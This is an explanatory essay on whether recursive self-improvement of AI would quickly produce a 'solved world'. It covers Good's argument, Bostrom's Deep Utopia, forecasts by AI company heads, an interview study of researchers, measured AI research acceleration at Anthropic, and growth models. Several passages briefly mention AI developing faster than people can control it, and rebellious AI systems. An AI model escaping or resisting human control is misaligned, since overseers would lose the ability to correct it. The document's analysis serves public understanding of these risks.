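# Would recursive self-improvement of AI quickly lead to good outcomes?

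## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would a "solved world" be?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process of AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones, with or without human involvement. Interest in RSI comes mostly from the possibility that it could cause an intelligence explosion, a sharp AI-driven acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Some people who build AI expect this acceleration to quickly end disease, poverty and most other practical problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), used the phrase "solved world" for a world in which technology and institutions have removed such problems. Critics reply that AI can become far more capable without the world becoming much better, and that the obstacles between more capable AI and a better world get too little attention.

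### Good's argument

The best-known form of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

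A machine better than people at everything intellectual is, almost by definition, also better at designing machines. But Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument for an explosion also rests on an unstated assumption that the designing can continue, with each system creating the next. Each system has to improve on the last by enough, above all at design, to keep the series going, and Ord allows that the gains might quickly fizzle out. The argument also doesn't specify how long each round takes. Good came closest to giving a speed in a note in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science.

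Good's argument also left open whether the outcome would be good. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had already described a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that people could use to design an even better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected the change to be abrupt, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to the critical size. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Yet the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building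 an ultraintelligent machine early. It is not obvious how he meant people to build the machine soon and still have time to prepare for it.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century. The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) raised a deeper objection in *Technological Singularity*. He argued that Good had not followed his own reasoning through, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison is loose, since rabbits did not build humans, but it does point to a weakness in Good's argument. Good's condition was that the machine would explain how to control it, which is little help to anyone who cannot yet trust its answers.

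### What people now mean by the phrase

Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who used it in 2001. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the term became popular on social media in June 2026 after the AI developer Anthropic reported how much of its software its Claude models were writing. By then people were using it for several quite different situations, which is one reason well-informed people can disagree about whether RSI has begun.

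In the mildest case, people direct the development of AI throughout and use existing AI to speed up parts of the work. Ord notes that researchers used AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation inside such networks. More recently, they have used it to write code for new systems and to run experiments.

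The situation is very different once AI replaces the human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this "easy RSI", though "easy" is relative. Laboratories would carry on as they do now, but with AI researchers in place of human ones, and one model would train the next from scratch.

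The same post contrasts this with "hard RSI", in which a system rewrites its own architecture to become more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The post's author suspects that neural networks cannot do this. A weaker version does exist. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent into a foundation model, a "harness" (the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and working routines), and the environment in which it acts. Researchers have found ways for agents to make lasting changes to the harness based on experience, without changing the underlying model.

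Liu and colleagues also point out that an agent can get steadily better at its tasks under a fixed update procedure without getting better at producing improvements, just as a pupil can do well under a good teacher without learning to teach. They call improvement recursive only when it reaches the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. Good's machine had both abilities by definition, because it surpassed people at everything. Real systems are more uneven, so progress in one ability is weak evidence of progress in the other.

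Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for the whole range from humans doing almost all the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it, whether or not this leads to an intelligence explosion. This broad sense is more convenient because it replaces the dispute over whether RSI has started with the measurable question of how much of the work AI has taken over. Full RSI, or a closed loop, is then the case where AI does all the work.

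### How developers build a model

Most of the leading systems are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and train the network by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text or code. A correction procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After many trillions of fragments, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning without anyone programming them in.

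A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips and can last months. No laboratory has enough of this computing power, known as compute, to try every idea at full size, so researchers do most of their work through experiments on small models. They change something, such as the mix of training data or the layout of the network, train one small model with the change and one without, and compare the two. Ideas that help a small model sometimes do nothing for a large one, so researchers test the promising ones at several sizes before using them in a full run.

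After the main training run, the network is good at continuing text but rather bad at following instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning uses that prediction as a score. The model attempts many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often supply the score instead. In some methods, the model produces its own training data. Liu and colleagues describe one called STaR, in which the model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter selects among them, and the model trains on those that remain.

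"AI doing AI research" means AI taking over parts of this work. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model a small engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, with the goal and the measure of success set from the start.

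A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 came closer to actual research. A group of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans picked the question and wrote the scoring rules. The agents did nearly everything else, including proposing hypotheses, designing every experiment, and sharing their findings with one another as they went. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

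As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. People still set the main directions and judge which results to trust, so self-improvement is not fully automated.

### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with what might happen if the development of AI goes wrong. His later book, *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely and ethically, "govern it well", and make good use of its powers. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and the world enters a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

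This goes well beyond ordinary utopias. The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that older utopian writing mostly kept the familiar problems and imagined people handling them better. For example, people still get sick, but everyone has free and excellent health care. Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes what Bostrom imagines instead. In a post-scarcity society there is plenty for everyone, and in a post-work society machines do the jobs. In a post-instrumental society, machines would also do better than people at almost anything people now do for their own benefit. Exercise would be pointless if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, and so would study if an AI could edit new knowledge into the brain.

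These examples rest on the idea of technological maturity. A reader's review on Goodreads quotes the book's definition, a condition in which a civilisation's capabilities give it nearly as much control over nature as anyone could achieve "in the fullness of time". This definition covers only what a civilisation can do, so a mature civilisation could still wage war or keep most of its members poor. For a solved world, Bostrom also has to suppose that the civilisation is well governed and uses its capabilities well.

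Bostrom does not predict that any of this will happen. The Independent places the book's technologically mature future anywhere from years to millennia away. He supposes a solved world to ask what purpose human life would have once nothing needed doing. He compares the exercise to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions may reveal what human values consist of, much as high-energy collisions reveal the constituents of matter. Hammerton finds him optimistic, but seldom definite, about whether people would find such a life good. *Deep Utopia* is not evidence that RSI leads to a solved world, because it assumes safe development and wise government. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and their critics is about whether these conditions would accompany RSI.

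### Capability, outcomes and the problems in between

Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of how people use it or who benefits. A good outcome is a lasting improvement in the lives of people and others who matter morally. Capability can grow without leading to good outcomes. For example, a country's builders might know how to put up sound, cheap flats in a few weeks, but planning rules forbid flats on most city land, homeowners who like high prices vote to keep the rules, and no bank will lend to the poorer families who would move in. If a new machine halved the building time, the country's capability would increase, but rents would stay high and tenants would gain next to nothing.

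The planning rules and the missing loans are intermediate problems in housing. In AI, an intermediate problem is one that somebody must handle between the automation of AI research and the arrival of broad benefits, either for the benefits to arrive at all or for them to be good. If the country scrapped all its planning rules and developers built cheap flats on a flood plain, people would get homes, but the homes would flood within a few years.

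Some intermediate problems, such as planning rules, already exist. The technology itself would create others, as Good had noticed by 1962. He expected intelligent machines to let medicine make "giant strides every month". He also expected this success to cause overpopulation, because disease would be gone, and unemployment, because robots would be so efficient. He wrote that the machines would need to offer useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for "the problems created by their own existence".

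## Who expects self-improving AI to solve the world's problems quickly, and why?

The best-known people who expect AI to solve most of the world's problems soon run the companies that build it. They know the technology well, but they also gain if investors and customers believe them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, admitted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI companies "can come off like propagandists" when they talk up AI's benefits.

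### What the heads of the AI companies have said

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes his plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. He repeated this to The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was two to three years away. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview.

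At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis said that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution" and arrive ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), which would mean about a century of change in a decade. His boldest forecast came earlier, when he claimed that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025). He talks more often about medicine. In August 2026, as he stopped running DeepMind day to day, he wrote to Google's staff that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health" (*Cure all disease*, 2026). He calls the future he hopes for "radical abundance", though Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he expects a turbulent decade on the way there.

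Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He argued that if AI let people do ten years of research in a year or a month, progress would obviously be very different. The world might, he suggested, solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

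In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more restrained in 2025, saying that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted in prinz, 2026, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*).

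These people don't all mean the same thing by "singularity". Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and told Semafor that to him the word means "the era that we're in". Amodei uses it to mean the idea that superior intelligence would transform the whole world within seconds or days. Altman's podcast remark is therefore a claim about how fast AI is developing and contains no forecast about disease or poverty.

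Amodei's forecast is the most detailed. He starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such a system could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI building better AI could speed up economic growth even further, but he feared that the economy would get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

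### Strong, moderate and conditional versions

The strong version of the claim is that AI will solve nearly all the world's problems within months or a few years of taking over its own development. The moderate version is that the world will make about a century of progress in about a decade. The conditional version is that such benefits will come only if society prepares and AI is aligned, meaning that its developers and society can accept its aims and behaviour. People can attach these conditions to a forecast of any speed.

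Almost none of the well-known figures hold the strong version without qualification. Altman's remark about space and Hassabis's about the galaxy come closest, but Altman qualified his with "maybe". He also said that abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" could theoretically give people anything else they wanted. Amodei rejects the strong version outright, arguing that building hardware and running experiments takes time even for a genius. He doubts that a hundred years of biology could fit into one year. He is more open to fitting a thousand years' worth into five to ten, because scientists could run many projects at once but would still have to wait for each result.

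Hassabis and Amodei both hold the moderate version. It is still an extraordinary forecast, but even if it came true, the world might be far from Bostrom's solved world. The century after 1926 brought antibiotics, the end of smallpox and much longer lives, but there was also another world war, and a great many people are still very poor. Another century of progress, however fast, could also leave some of today's problems unsolved.

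Most of these people also attach conditions. Amodei says *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen "if everything goes right". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses a century of progress in a decade only after assuming that people have already dealt with rebellious AI systems, terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment. He thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". Altman suggests solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

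Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), a summary of his conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, reports that he called RSI frightening. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers AI one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself, but he wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think building it carries no risk. Anthropic expects that AI able to build itself could do "enormous good" in science and healthcare, but that it might also make humans more likely to lose control. Several heads of AI companies joined a call in September 2026 to slow development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

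It would therefore be misleading to cite any of these people for the view that RSI will produce a good world by itself. Still, their conditions are much harder to meet than to state. Altman's essay includes "Solve the alignment problem" in a list of two items, although nobody yet knows how to do it. Amodei at least spends most of a long essay on what could go wrong and what to do about it.

### The five steps of the argument

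The claim is easier to assess in parts. For self-improving AI to lead quickly to a good world, five things have to happen:

1. AI takes over AI research. It must handle the research decisions as well as the engineering.
2. Capability grows fast. The gains must not fizzle out, and each round must be short.
3. AI solves the technical problems. This assumes that the main thing missing is intelligence, and that a lack of data or the slowness of experiments won't hold up the work for long.
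4. The solutions spread quickly. Regulators have to approve them, firms and patients have to adopt them, and they have to reach the poor.
5. The result is a good world. Whoever controls the technology has to use it well, and the new problems it creates must not be as bad as the old ones.

The whole claim is less certain than any of its five steps, because each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. If each step had an illustrative 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Partial success could still be worth a great deal. AI can also help science without improving itself, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did by predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its creators a Nobel Prize.

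The proponents argue for the technical steps much more fully than for the social ones. On the automation of AI research, Amodei cites the code that AI already writes at Anthropic. Fortune reports that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on developing models, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Amodei expects capability to grow fast because of this feedback, in which AI helps to build better AI, and because of "scaling laws", the finding that AI gets predictably better as developers add computing power and training. Altman adds a physical version of the feedback, in which robots build more robots and the chip factories and data centres that AI needs. Musk's and Zuckerberg's remarks are also about AI development and don't discuss what would follow from it.

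*Machines of Loving Grace* gives little reason to believe that RSI will produce powerful AI. Amodei deliberately sets aside the question of when such AI will arrive. His timeline begins once it exists, and he argues about what it could do from then on.

He pays more attention than the others do to how solutions would spread. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing things, because corruption, weak institutions and public distrust get in the way. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". He also notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that many effects on society may come a few years after powerful AI arrives.

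Altman mostly relies on history. People found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution, so he expects them to "assimilate new tools quickly" this time. But people had generations to adjust to the Industrial Revolution. That precedent is not very reassuring if Hassabis is right that the coming change will be ten times faster.

The proponents say least about why the result would be good. Amodei thinks AI will naturally tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy, since it can help tyrants as easily as their opponents. He writes that people would have to fight for a good outcome. Altman mentions good governance in passing in his essay and leaves society to decide the "broad bounds". Hassabis wants "smart regulation" that can keep up with the technology, but he told The Wall Street Journal that bad regulation is worse than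 none. All three hope that governments and the public will make wise decisions, which better AI does not guarantee.

### The best reasons for the claim

Past technology made life much better. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and that better fertilisers, pesticides and machines saved millions of people from hunger. Altman calls scientific progress the biggest driver of progress overall. If science has done this much at human speed, faster science should do more. But some past progress also depended on things other than science. Smallpox disappeared because governments and health workers ran a worldwide campaign, and Amodei attributes the rapid growth of several East Asian economies partly to good decisions by their planners.

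Many problems also last only because nobody has had the right idea yet. Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it as a general editing tool, which shows that a lack of insight can hold medicine back for a generation. Amodei adds that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He infers that many brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This inference is a little quick, because the successful human researchers may also have the best laboratories, and a list of successes leaves out equally clever people who spent decades on problems they could not solve.

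The most striking evidence is AI's recent progress. In January 2026 Amodei recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. By that summer, Axios reports, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Predictions that a technical problem is decades beyond AI now have a poor record.

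But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician needs no laboratory or patients and a computer can check a proof in full. Progress from AlphaFold to new medicines has been much slower. 澎湃新闻 reports that Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun off in 2021 to develop drugs with such tools, was still preparing for its first human trial in October 2026. The recent results are strong evidence that AI can solve hard technical problems whose answers are quick to check, but weaker evidence about problems whose answers take years to test.

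### What 25 researchers thought

The heads of AI companies are a small group with a stake in the answer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed working researchers instead. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed each spoke with them for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers on RSI and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or nonprofits.

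At most two of the 25 participants dismissed RSI as impossible. Seventeen described a similar route to it, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then at AI research as a whole. Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that transform a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with the ideas.

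Field and colleagues attribute the split between companies and universities partly to culture. Company researchers discuss RSI regularly, with encouragement from their leaders, and have watched many earlier objections to AI progress fail. University researchers gain respect for being sceptical, and one participant said colleagues may treat anyone who raises the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". But companies also tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they need to impress investors. It is hard to say which group's judgement these pressures distort more.

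Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Their expectations about access also matter to whether benefits would spread quickly. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep the models most useful for AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The usual reasons given for keeping the models private were that companies would want to stay ahead of competitors and would need their scarce computing power for their own research.

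About six in seven of the people invited to join the study did not take part, and the sample was not random. Field developed the categories for sorting the answers alone, and Claude, an AI system, then sorted the answers for the main comparisons between groups. Some of the counts are also imprecise. For example, the paper's summary reports that 17 of the 25 interviewees expect companies or governments to keep advanced systems for themselves, which is more than the main text suggests. The interviews also took place before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some of the sceptics' minds. The study's main limit is that Field and colleagues asked about automation, access, risk and regulation, and did not set out to learn whether researchers expect more capable AI to cure diseases or end poverty. The interviews are therefore mainly evidence about the first two steps.

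## How fast would AI improve once AI does the research?

In the 2025 interviews, researchers described what they expected. Since then, Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own work AI does, and outsiders have tried to measure how much faster its models are improving. Nobody can yet measure how fast AI would improve if it did all the research. Forecasts of that speed come from mathematical models, whose results depend heavily on a few poorly known numbers.

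### How much of the work AI does now

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In March, the median guess among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with the best Claude model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks that guess was somewhat high too, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

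AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. In Anthropic's test of how much each new model can speed up code, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would go 52 times faster, but the comparison with a person is fair. In a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between what the weak model could do alone and what the strong one could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week.

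Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because it covers only moments when they had chosen badly.

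The fastest change is in the share of Anthropic's development work that Claude leads while people supervise. It rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude's horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting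 harder to measure. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, and Chan and colleagues estimate about every three. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend lasts, AI could by mid-2028 finish research projects that take a person several months.

AI seems to do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google recorded on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Ord adds that the horizon could in theory go to infinity without AI matching people in general, because an infinite horizon would only mean that AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

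### How much faster progress has become

AI can take over a great deal of work without speeding up progress much, so METR looked directly at whether progress had sped up. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

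The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

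Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Its public estimate was also a little lower than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

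METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But researchers also use compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, five times as much labour makes progress about 2.4 times as fast, while five times as much of both makes it five times as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. This matters for forecasts of a software-driven intelligence explosion, because in that scenario the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

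Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much faster researchers must have become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capability grows through training compute as well as better software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace by itself. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of about four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten.

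Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double the pace of AI progress, while Anthropic had suggested that it would take about a fortyfold speed-up. On either figure, AI has to make researchers several times faster to make AI progress twice as fast. A claimed productivity gain at a laboratory therefore implies a smaller increase in how fast its models improve.

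### A simple model of the feedback

What happens next depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the one after it. The standard model puts this in one equation. Let A be the capability of AI on some numerical scale. Better AI does better research, so the rate at which A rises depends on A:

dA/dt = k × A^m

Here dA/dt is the rate of improvement, k sets the initial pace, and the exponent m sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(m−1). If m is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If m is less than 1, the rate falls as AI improves, because the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. If m is greater than 1, the rate keeps rising.

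Starting from A = 1, reaching a given level A takes (1 − A^(1−m)) / ((m − 1) × k), or ln(A) / k when m is exactly 1. If capability at first grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, k is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the waiting times are as follows.

| Exponent m | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Ten-thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 16 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
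| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

In the bottom row, going from a hundredfold to a ten-thousandfold gain takes about two months. Soon afterwards, 1.8 years from the start, A becomes infinite in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The model has to stop matching reality before that date, but it could still describe a large part of the rise.

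Early data would not show which row applies. After one year, capability would have grown 2.4-fold, 3-fold or 4.9-fold, and measures of AI capability are too rough to tell these apart reliably. A "threefold" gain in capability also means little unless the scale is specified. Ord points out that the same chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line when measured in Elo points, the usual rating of chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

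### From research effort to a tenfold speed-up

Economists get around part of this problem by counting efficiency, meaning how much computing power AI software needs for a given result. They then split the feedback into two effects:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, given that some duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives an equation of the earlier form, with m = 1 + λ − β.

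Most of the debate concerns a different number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. This is roughly how many times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour. The numbers r and m are easy to confuse because both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, for example, r is 2 while m is only 1.2, so using r as the exponent in the growth equation would predict much more explosive growth than the figures support.

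Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But the 90% intervals are very wide, and for two of the subfields they extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour crudely, by counting the people who published papers in each subfield.

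Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Their averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. (Because β is almost exactly 1, r and m are both about 1.39 here.) Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate is ten times higher after roughly eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about today's pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

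The calculation is correct, but it depends on several favourable assumptions. The 17 months start only once AI does all of the research. The calculation also assumes that returns stay at their historical level and that neither compute nor data runs short. Chan and colleagues further assume that more capable systems add research labour in proportion to the gain in efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If λ − β were 0.1 instead of 0.39, so that r was about 1.1, the same method would give about five years instead of 17 months.

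The estimate of r may also be too high because developers were adding chips very quickly over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the progress that looks like better software may have come from the chips or have worked only because of them. But progress could also be faster than estimated, since most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. A more capable AI might also be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones, just as many average researchers may not add up to one brilliant one.

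The calculation may underestimate the initial pace of progress, because it starts from today's pace even though the research workforce could jump on the day AI reached expert level. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems and OpenAI used the chips for nothing else.

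### Why generation time matters

Ord showed in August 2026 that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a vertical asymptote, although the simple equation suggests otherwise. For example, if capability A improves at a rate of A × log(A), it grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date. He thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others multiplied.

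Ord's larger objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while AI systems improve in rounds. Humans or AIs must design, train and deploy each system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes three months, a laboratory completes only four rounds a year, and each round adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow very fast, even squaring itself every round, without reaching infinity in finite time.

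An asymptote occurs only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and capability becomes infinite by the end of it even if each round adds only one unit. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, so no asymptote occurs however much each round adds.

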